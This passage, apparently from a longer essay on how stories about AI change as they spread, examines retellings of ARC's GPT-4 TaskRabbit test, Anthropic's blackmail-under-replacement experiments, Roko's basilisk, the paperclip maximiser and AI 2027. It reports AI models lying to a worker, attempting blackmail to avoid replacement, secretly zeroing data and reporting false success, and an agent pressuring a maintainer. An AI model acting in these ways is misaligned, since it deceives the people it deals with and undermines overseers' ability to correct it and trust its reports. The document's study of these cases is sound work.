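Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) summarises one of the tests. In the summary, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model replies that it isn't and says it needs help because of a vision impairment.

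The summary attracted more attention than the evaluators had expected, and they later published a transcript. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, much of the plan came from people. In the prompt, the evaluators told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to "hire a human" to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown), an e-mail address and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a tool for GPT-4 to use a web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions for typing and clicking and described each page to it in text.

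The worker opened the account without asking who Mary Brown was. GPT-4 then tried to check that the account worked, but the login page had another CAPTCHA. It proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that it could not solve CAPTCHAs but its Tasker could. GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but then met one more CAPTCHA.

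When GPT-4 next returned to the chat, the worker asked whether it was a robot. Nobody had told GPT-4 what to reply. In reasoning the worker could not see, it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse, and it then claimed the vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 had left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip and returned to the login page. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker further and ended the test, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

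Early reporters had only OpenAI's summary to work from. A March 2023 news story noted that OpenAI had not said which prompts the testers used or whether people had helped. Someone reposted that story on an Iowa sports forum under the title *the robot apocalypse is nigh*. In May 2023 a columnist in The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot had lied "to protect itself and solve a task". Nothing in the transcript threatens GPT-4, so the self-protection looks like assimilation to the familiar story of a machine that fears being switched off.

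By autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari was telling the story on American television. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay by Amanda Gefter, quotes him telling it on the talk show *Morning Joe*. In his version, GPT-4 failed when OpenAI "gave it a test to solve captcha puzzles", then went to TaskRabbit and fooled a worker who had become suspicious. One of the hosts called the example terrifying, and when Harari told it on *The Daily Show* the audience gasped.

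On television, Harari left out context that he had included in print. Tony (2024), a blogger at the City University of New York, reposted the essay that Harari wrote for the New York Times that September in *Yuval Noah Harari asks*. The essay names ARC, describes the episode as one of several experiments and quotes GPT-4's private reasoning. But Harari changed the task in both versions. The evaluators told GPT-4 to hire a human, whereas Harari says they told it to get past a CAPTCHA, so hiring someone appears to be GPT-4's own idea. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), an academic paper, also gives the task as solving a CAPTCHA, even though it quotes the researcher's hint.

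In his book *AI Valley*, the journalist Gary Rivlin reduced the episode to one sentence, in which the model hires a human to solve CAPTCHAs and "then lied about it". The blogger behind *Modern-day Ghost Stories* read it and went looking for the original documents, wondering how a program that could not solve a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anyone. The model had a debit card and a researcher to fill in the form. The blogger found an analysis by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. By the blogger's account, Mitchell had pointed out that GPT-4 received massive human support and only had to communicate with a worker who would open the account.

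Seven tellings differ on four facts as follows:

| Telling | Evaluators told it to hire someone | A researcher gave a hint | A researcher worked the browser | The CAPTCHA expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | No | No | No | No |
| Harari in the New York Times, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Harari on television, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
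| *Modern-day Ghost Stories* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quanta Magazine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dharna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" means that the telling leaves the fact out. The last row is a scholarly version from August 2026, taken from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour and checked their accuracy. This version restores the human help and adds that the lie "was the model's choice", which is the fairest short summary of the case. But it ends with the worker solving the puzzle, without mentioning that the solution came too late.

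Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's summary, which had already left out the prompts and the human help, so he did not invent its errors. As with the drone story, the greatest loss of detail occurred at or near the source, and later tellers removed little more.

People who try to play down the story make mistakes too. Futurism reported that the model "was prompted that it 'should not reveal that I am a robot'", which presents GPT-4's own reasoning as an order from its testers. According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, ARC's staff directed GPT-4 to log in to the new account, but in the transcript it decides to do so unprompted. Quanta Magazine corrected its essay in April 2026 because the first version misdescribed how people had guided the model, but the corrected text still attributes the experiment's instructions to OpenAI's researchers instead of ARC's. Gefter also argues that the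 vision impairment was just a statistically likely excuse for a woman named Mary Brown who can't solve a CAPTCHA. That may explain the choice of excuse, but not the line before it, in which the model writes that it is a robot and should hide the fact.

ARC's evaluators soon changed their method. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four AI agents attempting 12 tasks, with a rule that people would not help an agent that got stuck. Overseers still stepped in for other reasons, such as to override refusals. The agents finished only the easiest tasks, and the evaluators judged them "far from capable" of copying themselves and surviving unaided. That judgement applies to the models of 2023, and today's models can use a browser without a researcher operating it for them.

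### The model that blackmailed an engineer, or an executive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing how the developer tested the model. In one test, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read e-mails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. The scenario left it a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Even when the e-mails described the new system as sharing its values, Claude attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

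In June, Anthropic published a separate study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI that monitors e-mail at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then learned that the company was changing direction and that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, would replace it at 5 p.m. with a system that had the opposite goals. It also learned that Johnson was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80, Qwen3-235B in 9, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until the researchers added to its prompt.

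The researchers built the scenario to produce this result. They implied that employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. In control versions, with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models attempted blackmail. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of this kind outside a test.

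Retellings often combine the two tests into a claim that Claude blackmailed an engineer 96 per cent of the time. Both details are accurate, but the engineer comes from the May test and the percentage from the June one. Anthropic's write-up of the June study may have encouraged the mixture. It offers the full story behind the May finding, and it describes the engineer in the May test as a "supervisor" in one place and a "company executive" in another. The merged version also leaves out Gemini, which had the same rate, so a result about the industry is retold as one about Claude alone.

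The system card already described a fictional engineer, so tellers only had to drop the word "fictional" to give the story a real victim. TechCrunch wrote in a May 2025 headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Someone who read only the headline could reasonably conclude that Anthropic engineers had tried to switch Claude off and that it had threatened them.

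A lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, shows how hard it can be to tell which test a story came from. In July 2025 he told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that "This has already happened." In a Quanta Magazine essay, Gefter compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The prompt in those transcripts had told the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost". But when Gefter asked Hinton for his source, he named a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. Her essay doesn't compare his account with that paragraph, so it doesn't establish how far he departed from it.

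Anthropic's researchers had reasons for using a contrived test. They closed off the alternatives so that any misbehaviour would take one form, which made it easier to count and to compare between models. They thought the exact scenarios unlikely to occur in practice but wanted to find such failures before companies gave AI agents more freedom. Their results also count against the charge that a contrived test proves nothing. The control versions show that the models were responding to the threat or the conflict and did not blackmail people merely because they could, and prompts tuned on Claude also worked on models from other companies.

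A further experiment tested whether the models were only playing along. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it called the situation real (21.4 per cent of the total), but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it called the situation an evaluation (64.8 per cent of the total). If the model had only been playing along, it should have attempted blackmail more often when it thought it was being tested. However, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers say they cannot be sure.

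A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four new kinds of failure in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They state in the opening summary that these "are not real-world incidents" but early warning signs. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a fictional research project and objects to an experiment. It secretly replaces the experiment's key data with zeros, reports that the run succeeded, and admits what it did only when the project leader asks direct questions. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did so in one of 20, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs.

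Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, the output also included a remark that the model might be in an evaluation. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and its explanation involves the stories about AI in its models' training text.

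By then an AI agent had also tried to coerce someone outside a test. Lynch and colleagues recall that a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The incident involved no secret affair or threat of shutdown, so the blackmail story had not come true in full. But while Anthropic could say in June 2025 that such behavior was known only from tests, that is no longer true.

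### What tellers keep, and where corrections go

In all three stories, tellers are most likely to leave out the people who set up the situation: whoever thought up the drone scenario, the evaluators who told GPT-4 to hire someone, and the researchers who blocked every alternative to blackmail. The machine then gets credit for the plan as well as the act.

The word "test" or "simulation" alone is more likely to survive retelling. Harari kept it when he spoke on television, and so did the speaker in the Instagram video. But it does little to keep the audience from being misled, because it leaves out the conditions of the test. A test in which GPT-4 decides on its own to hire a human is very different from one in which the testers prompt it to. In the drone story, even "simulation" was an exaggeration, since there had been no simulation.

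Every retelling keeps the act against a person. The drone kills, GPT-4 lies, and Claude makes its threat. Tellers also keep a short line of speech if the source has one. On television, Harari changed the task and left out the evaluators, but he still had GPT-4 answering "No, I'm not a robot". Hardly anything survived ten conversations in the triclosan chains, so such lines probably survive in large part because tellers can copy them from print. The expired CAPTCHA was just as easy to copy, but nearly everyone has left it out, perhaps because it spoils the ending for those who find GPT-4 frightening and adds little for those who want to show that people did most of the work.

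The errors in versions that play down the TaskRabbit story also fit the triclosan experiment. Participants who saw less danger tended to filter out the alarming statements, just as worried participants filtered out the reassuring ones. Someone who thinks the story is hype has a similar reason to remember more human control than there was.

The drone story was the easiest to correct, because a named official could say that the event had not happened, and editors could fit that into a headline. The TaskRabbit story is harder to correct because a worker really was lied to. An accurate correction has to concede this, the most memorable part, and then explain the prompt, the hint and the simulated browser. ARC had published its account by the time Harari told the story on television, but it made no difference to his version. The blackmail tests needed no correction, since Anthropic stated from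 the start that the company and its staff were fictional. People who left that fact out when retelling the story had it in front of them or one click away.

None of the fact-checkers measured how many people saw a correction after hearing one of the stories, so we have only scattered examples of how far the corrections reached. One of the more durable examples is in the AI Incident Database, which lists the TaskRabbit test as Incident 498 and also includes the tank story. The TaskRabbit entry attributes the account to the model's researchers, but it names the TaskRabbit worker and OpenAI as parties the system allegedly harmed.

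## How thought experiments and scenarios become legends and fiction

The drone story became news because a speaker described a thought experiment as something the Air Force had done. Other thought experiments, such as a future AI torturing people or a machine turning a city into paperclips, have become legends without anyone claiming that they happened. People debate whether such things could happen, and often whether some group of clever people believes that they will.

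### The argument behind Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. The argument was about a future AI that is enormously powerful and benevolent, and it relied on an idea from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

The site's own later account, LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, introduces the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular decision theory, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10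 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory, which takes such correlations into account even when neither choice causes the other. In principle, the two players need not be alive at the same time.

Roko applied this reasoning to threats:

1. A future AI will pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Yudkowsky had proposed this goal under the name "coherent extrapolated volition".
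2. Such an AI would want people to build it as early as possible, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
3. People today can predict how the AI will behave, and the AI can later work out what they predicted. Their choices and its choices are therefore correlated, like those of the two copies.
4. The AI could commit itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give more.
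5. It would especially target people who had thought about this argument, because they are best able to model its reasoning.

The AI could punish people who had died before it existed only if it could simulate them accurately, and the threat would frighten them only if they cared about a copy as they do about themselves. RationalWiki, a site that has long criticised LessWrong, lists both conditions in its own article, *Roko's basilisk*, along with about ten others.

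Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and he wanted to replace the proposed goal with one under which the AI could not use threats. He also suggested that anxious donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give away the winnings, since they would win in some branch of a quantum universe.

The main objection is that the AI gains nothing by carrying out its threat. Suppose the world it has helped to create is worth V, and punishing people costs it c:

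value if it punishes = V − c

value if it does not = V

Punishment cannot change what people did in the past, so the AI does better without it whenever punishing costs anything at all. A defender of the argument can reply that a timeless AI chooses a general policy, and that a policy of punishing may pay if enough people give in:

value of the threat = (extra chance that people help because of it × value of their help) − expected cost of punishing

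But if people ignore such threats, the extra chance falls to zero and the AI can only lose by punishing them. Yudkowsky therefore recommended ignoring them. He also pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough about the AI's reasoning to rule out such a bluff. It is also just as easy to imagine a rival AI that punishes people for helping the first one, an objection Roko himself made in 2020.

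These objections are strong enough that nobody needs to fear the basilisk, although decision theorists have not formally proved which theories resist blackmail. Most LessWrong users who read the argument rejected it, but the story spread anyway, mostly among people who had never read the post.

### One person's nightmares

Yudkowsky answered Roko with a furious comment, partly in capitals, telling him not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. Within four hours of the post's appearance, he had deleted it and the discussion. He banned the subject from the site until October 2015. He later called the deletion a huge mistake and explained that he had never thought Roko's version correct, but feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. Readers could hardly have guessed all this from the comment, which sounds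 as if he saw a danger.

The story's frightened readers first appear in Roko's post, where he wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had been worried to the point of terrible nightmares and wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky's deletion notice then referred to "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk for Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post of July 2026, quotes his article as saying that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Neither Roko's comment about the nightmares nor the deletion notice mentions a breakdown.

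The idea certainly distressed some people. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article partly because worried LessWrong readers, who had nowhere else to discuss it, were emailing them for help. Roko returned to LessWrong a few months later and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, 8.8 per cent of the 1,606 people who answered the question had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 11.8 per cent had too, but only because they worried about everything. On a separate question, 804 people reported worrying about it for at least a few seconds. The longest spell was an hour or less for 711 of them and a week or longer for 25. Seventy-five people thought the argument correct, including eight who had also said they did not know what it was. The respondents were self-selected, and such a survey reveals little about the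 very few people who later acted on fears of this kind. Still, the results suggest that some readers suffered lasting distress, but that this was rare.

Auerbach qualified his headline by telling readers that the basilisk posed no threat to anyone who did not accept the theories behind it. But he added that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of them. This changed what the legend was about, because readers who found the AI absurd could still wonder whether a group of programmers was afraid of it. By 2026 even denials made little difference. The July blog post concedes that some people worried about AI reject every version of the basilisk, but still presents the story as typical of their thinking.

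Retellers also reversed Roko's conclusion. He had argued against building the AI, but in the usual version people must help build it or suffer. RationalWiki's article contains both versions. Its introduction compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case hell exists, and presents the basilisk as a reason to give money to the cause. Roko's wish to change the AI's design appears much further down. The comparison with Pascal lasted, and scholars such as Beth Singler (*Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*) and Kwiatkowski (*Punished by the Future*) have studied the story as a kind of religion.

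Other details changed too. The science blog The Last Word on Nothing, which calls the basilisk "internet folklore", misdates Roko's post to 2011 and makes the torture eternal, though Roko wrote only of a "living hell". It also mentions offshoots in which the AI uses time travel to fetch its victims from the past. Time travel is an understandable addition because it replaces the hardest premise in the argument with an idea familiar from films.

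The Conversation reduced the argument to a dilemma. If people help create an all-powerful AI, they guarantee their own obsolescence, and if they don't, it may punish them for eternity. This version omits the donors and the AI's good intentions. The article also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a person has to be clever to think of "a genuinely dangerous thought", but leaves out his doubt, a few lines earlier in the same comment, that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough to be in danger.

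### A story that endangers its readers

Creepypasta are short horror stories that people copy from site to site, often without an author's name. In one common type, reading the story puts the reader in danger. The Ghost in My Machine (2017), a horror website, published an entry of this type about the basilisk. The entry imitates an official file and calls the basilisk "subject". It suggests that the deletion of Roko's post may have been part of the basilisk's plan, and recommends that nobody discuss the basilisk or even think about it. It then tells readers that it is already too late for them. A list of real sources follows, including the Slate article and the pages on RationalWiki and LessWrong.

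Roko's argument suited this form unusually well because its fifth premise put readers at risk for having read it. It resembles a chain letter that threatens whoever breaks the chain, except that passing on the basilisk exposes others without protecting the sender. One Twitter user compared it to The Game, a long-running joke in which anyone who thinks of The Game loses and has to announce it, which makes everyone within earshot lose too.

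The name "Roko's basilisk" also came from horror fiction. For some months LessWrong users called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post". A commenter had compared it with "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford about a picture, called a basilisk, that destroys the minds of people who see it. In early 2011 another user called Roko's text "Roko's basilisk", and the name stuck, so people knew how they were expected to react before they had heard the argument.

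Writers now treat the warning as part of the story. The web address of IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* describes a banned thought experiment "you might regret reading about". Even a later forum post that discusses the idea seriously, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, begins by advising anxious readers to stop and come back when they feel calmer.

### How the ban helped

LessWrong users often posted far-fetched extensions of the site's ideas. According to RationalWiki, other users voted nearly all of them down and forgot them. Roko's post, which Yudkowsky deleted, became famous. The comparison is rough, since Roko's post was also more frightening than most, but it suggests that the ban contributed to its fame. People who try to suppress something online often draw attention to it instead. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an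 aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

The ban also gave outsiders a reason to think that the LessWrong community believed the argument. They could not read the post, but they could see that the site's founder had removed it. A few months later, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that the site was suppressing an idea too horrible to know, and added, "Yes they really do believe that."

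Meanwhile, the people best placed to answer the argument were not allowed to discuss it on their own site. When Yudkowsky deleted the argument, he also deleted comments full of counterarguments, so readers who were already worried were less likely to find a rebuttal. Secrecy plays the same role in Branwen's reconstruction of the tank story.

For several years, RationalWiki was therefore the main source on the basilisk. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned it in 2014, LessWrong users joked about it in a thread called *Todays xkcd*, and one observed that RationalWiki's page was solidly at the top of Google's results. In the 2016 survey, 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's post, 314 said they had found it on RationalWiki, and 222 said they had heard it by word of mouth.

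Finally, the ban gave the argument a plot. The deletion added a forbidden text, a furious guardian and some unnamed victims to a dispute in decision theory that had no characters or events. People could then tell the story without understanding the theory.

Nobody can say how much of the basilisk's fame is due to the ban. Successful bans leave little evidence, so people mostly remember the failures. Interest also grew slowly, and the name did not begin to trend on Google until late 2012, more than two years after the deletion.

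### What the paperclip maximiser was supposed to show

Yudkowsky is also central to the history of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips. Nobody banned this story, and teachers and journalists often use it to introduce AI risk. Its plot has hardly changed in more than twenty years, but the people who tell it disagree about what causes the disaster.

The best-known early version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have any goal at all, even one as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist attempts to change it. A well-meaning team might build such a machine by making a serious mistake in designing its goals, though he did not specify the mistake. The machine would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into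 paperclip factories. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he retold the story with an AI that manages a factory and is told to maximise paperclip production. In this version, the paperclips had an ordinary commercial explanation, and the fault lay in a goal that somebody had given the machine.

GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2020 copy of LessWrong's reference entry, does not specify where the machine's goal comes from. It stresses that even a competent designer with no malice could build a machine that destroys humanity, and that seemingly harmless values could be enough. It says paperclips were chosen as the example because no one is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and because paperclips stir up little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

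A later version of the entry, GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, adds that many people had misunderstood the lesson. They thought humans had given the AI the wrong goal by telling it to make paperclips, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which humans give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. To make this clearer, the entry now uses the term "squiggle maximizer" for an AI that fills the universe with molecular shapes.

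The entry's editors have also changed the story of its origin. In the edit history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, an older version traces the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003. The newer version credits a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians, a 1990s and 2000s mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In the same revision, an editor changed a flat statement of the intended lesson into a report of what Yudkowsky "has since stated" it was. Tellers usually drop qualifiers, so this addition is unusual, but it is sensible because an author's later account of what he meant is not the same as a record from the time.

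In the popular version, a person tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys far too literally. The plot is very old. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then cannot eat, and the sorcerer's apprentice cannot stop the broom he has ordered to fetch water. Listeners who know such tales will easily hear the paperclip story as another one, which is an example of assimilation.

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the machine's place. The player clicks a button to make one paperclip at a time, then buys wire, adjusts the price and automates production. Solving human problems, such as curing cancer, earns the trust of the people in charge, which the player spends on more computing power. With enough computing power, the player can release a fleet of hypnotic drones, after which people no longer matter. The player spends the rest of the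 game turning the Earth and then the universe into paperclips. The machine behaves well as long as it needs people, and no badly worded command causes the catastrophe. Players go along with it because they want to see the number of paperclips rise.

| Version | Where the goal comes from | What the danger is |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | A mistake in designing the goals | Great power in the service of an arbitrary aim, with no way to correct it |
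| Bostrom's book, 2014 | A factory's production target | An ordinary goal without a limit |
| LessWrong's entry, 2020 | Left open | Values that look harmless |
| Yudkowsky's later account | The AI's own internal processes | Makers cannot control which goal a system ends up with |
| *Universal Paperclips* | The rules of the game | A machine that is helpful until it no longer needs people |
| Popular version | A badly worded command | Obedience that is too literal |

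The differences matter because each cause calls for a different remedy. If the trouble is bad wording, people can phrase their commands more carefully or build a machine that understands what they mean. Today's language models do usually understand such requests, but that doesn't solve the problem in Yudkowsky's version, where the machine may understand its makers perfectly and still pursue a different goal. Someone who knows only the popular version, though, could reasonably conclude that the problem has gone away.

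On LessWrong, some users defend the popular version of the paperclip story as a good story for beginners, though they agree that nobody expects events to happen that way. Fraser defended the tank story on similar grounds. But the tank story at least teaches a lesson that experts accept, while the popular paperclip story teaches a different lesson from the one Yudkowsky says he intended.

### AI 2027: a forecast with a year in its title

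Thought experiments are hard to refute because they have no dates, but *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, gives a date for almost every event. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They presented it as a scenario, a detailed account of one way the next few years could go, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

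In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 its AI programs better than the best humans, and by the end of the year it far exceeds people at almost everything. In October, news leaks that the latest system appears to be misaligned, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings. In the first, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the company slows down and switches to systems that people can monitor more easily, and humanity survives, although a handful of people end up with enormous power.

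The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely for AI to reach the key milestones. Their median years, by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would have reached those milestones, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028. The modal year can still be more likely wrong than right. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode but has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong.

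A detailed scenario is also less likely than any one of its parts. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

RationalWiki, borrowing from Yudkowsky, makes the same point about the basilisk, that extra conditions make a story more convincing but less probable. *AI 2027* was written with this in mind and never claimed that events would follow its text step by step. It includes the detail because writing it forces a forecaster to think through how one event would lead to the next. But detail also helps a story spread, and the title names a year without any hint of doubt, so an important qualifier was missing at the source, as it was in the drone and TaskRabbit stories.

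Some retellings then turned the scenario into a prophecy. In the summer of 2025 the BBC World Service introduced it to viewers as a research paper predicting that AI would go rogue in 2027 and cause human extinction within a decade. That summary leaves out the ending in which people survive, and it presents the most likely year as a prediction. A widely watched video from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, included both endings.

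The authors have revised their dates more than once. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their median estimates had been later. That month Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December the group published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than their old one had. In January 2026 the Guardian reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

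A forecaster who changes an estimate in response to new evidence is doing the job properly. The headline makes Kokotajlo sound more like a preacher postponing the end of the world, and suggests he had been forecasting the year of extinction all along. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier because AI had been improving faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, close to where he had started. Anyone who had heard only about the January delay would have thought the group was still backing away from its forecast.

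### Skynet, HAL and borrowed folklore

When people retell a new claim about AI, they often have an old film in mind, which supplies a face, a voice or a motive that the real machine lacks. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), speaks in a calm voice, watches the crew through a red lens, and kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Skynet, from *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military defence network that becomes conscious and starts a nuclear war against humanity.

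The drone story needed little change to fit Skynet, since it already had a weapon that turns on its own side. The blackmail tests look more like HAL, who discovers the plan to disconnect him by reading the astronauts' lips, much as Claude read e-mails about its planned replacement. The resemblance is real, because the researchers were testing whether a model would resist being replaced. But a listener thinking of HAL will probably also assume that Claude was afraid to die, which the tests did not show.

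The basilisk fits these images badly, but people retelling the story have changed it to match. RationalWiki stresses that Roko's AI is the friendly one that people get if everything goes right, not an evil machine like HAL or Skynet. It is supposed to be cruel because it cares about everyone it could have saved. In Slate, Auerbach nevertheless joked about bowing down to an "evil machine overlord". Making the AI a villain makes the story easier to tell, but leaves out Roko's objection to a well-meant design.

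The popular image of HAL keeps the red lens and the refusal to open the door but leaves out most of his story. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL breaks down because his orders conflict. He is built to report information accurately, but mission planners have told him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. Clarke's explanation is quite close to what researchers now mean by misalignment, and it puts much of the blame on the planners. Popular versions leave out the planners, just as retellings of the TaskRabbit test leave out the evaluators.

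Fiction has in turn borrowed from the legends. RationalWiki's list of works that use the basilisk or something like it includes a comic, a murder mystery set at a conference of people who fear it, and an episode of *Doctor Who* about a book whose readers kill themselves. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video. According to The Conversation, Elon Musk later thought of the same pun, found that she had already used it, and wrote to her, which led to their relationship. Many people presumably first heard of Roko's argument through celebrity gossip.

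Other writers present their stories as folklore with no named author, as the creators of Slender Man did. Contemporary Legend's *Creepy Pasta, Digital Horror, and Legend Formation Across Interactive Media* (2025) includes studies of the Backrooms, an endless maze of empty rooms, and of Herobrine, a figure said to haunt the game Minecraft. Herobrine was never in the game, but the developers joined in the joke by repeatedly listing "Removed Herobrine" among the changes in new versions, which gave players an official denial they could doubt.

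There is a similar ghost story about AI. In 2022 an artist who goes by Supercomposite described how an image generator kept producing the same haggard, red-cheeked woman, whom she named Loab. When she combined the pictures with others, the woman kept reappearing, often in gruesome scenes. Supercomposite told it as a haunting in a series of posts with the pictures attached. Ordinary explanations include the way these systems group similar images and the artist's choice of which results to pursue and publish. But she declined to name the program, so nobody else could repeat the search and see whether Loab appeared.

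## What forums, podcasts and short videos keep and drop

Supercomposite could tell Loab's story in a series of posts because each post had room for a picture and a few words about it. Other stories about AI spread through comment threads, three-hour interviews, stage talks and clips of a minute or less. Tellers fit their material to the space and the audience, so the same claim can change from one channel to another.

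### Loab and the picture thread

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Priegnitz studied Loab as folklore. The press reports he collected began in September 2022 and contained much the same origin story. The artist asked an image generator for the opposite of the actor Marlon Brando and got a logo with a skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". She then asked for the opposite of the logo, wondering whether Brando would come back, and got Loab instead.

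Priegnitz places Loab in a tradition of cursed images. In 1985 the British tabloid The Sun blamed a series of house fires on mass-produced paintings of a crying boy, which supposedly survived the flames. Strictly speaking, Loab isn't cursed, because nobody has reported that she harmed them. He therefore calls her "folkloresque", Michael Dylan Foster's word for something that resembles folklore in general without coming from any particular tradition. He also compares her to the gremlins that Allied airmen blamed when new equipment failed in the Second World War.

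Priegnitz's other label, reverse ostension, fits Loab less well. The Slender Man legend grew because many users invented sightings of him. For Loab, Priegnitz cites the artist and the press, but no stories that other people added. He also describes Loab's origins as vague, although the reports agree on who found her and how.

### Comment threads in Estonia

Commenters have much less space than Supercomposite had, and usually no pictures. In *Narrating Artificial Intelligence (AI) in 2023*, Tins studied what Estonians wrote about AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared. He found 22 comment threads containing stories about AI in May 2023 and 15 more in September. They came from a news site, a technology forum, a Facebook group for AI enthusiasts and several Telegram groups. He left out comments without a narrative form and sorted the rest into six types.

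He also matched each type with the character roles that the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp had found in wonder tales. Propp defined seven roles, each by what the character does in the plot. A donor, for instance, gives the hero something magical, and a false hero claims credit for what someone else did.

| Type of story | AI's role in Propp's terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
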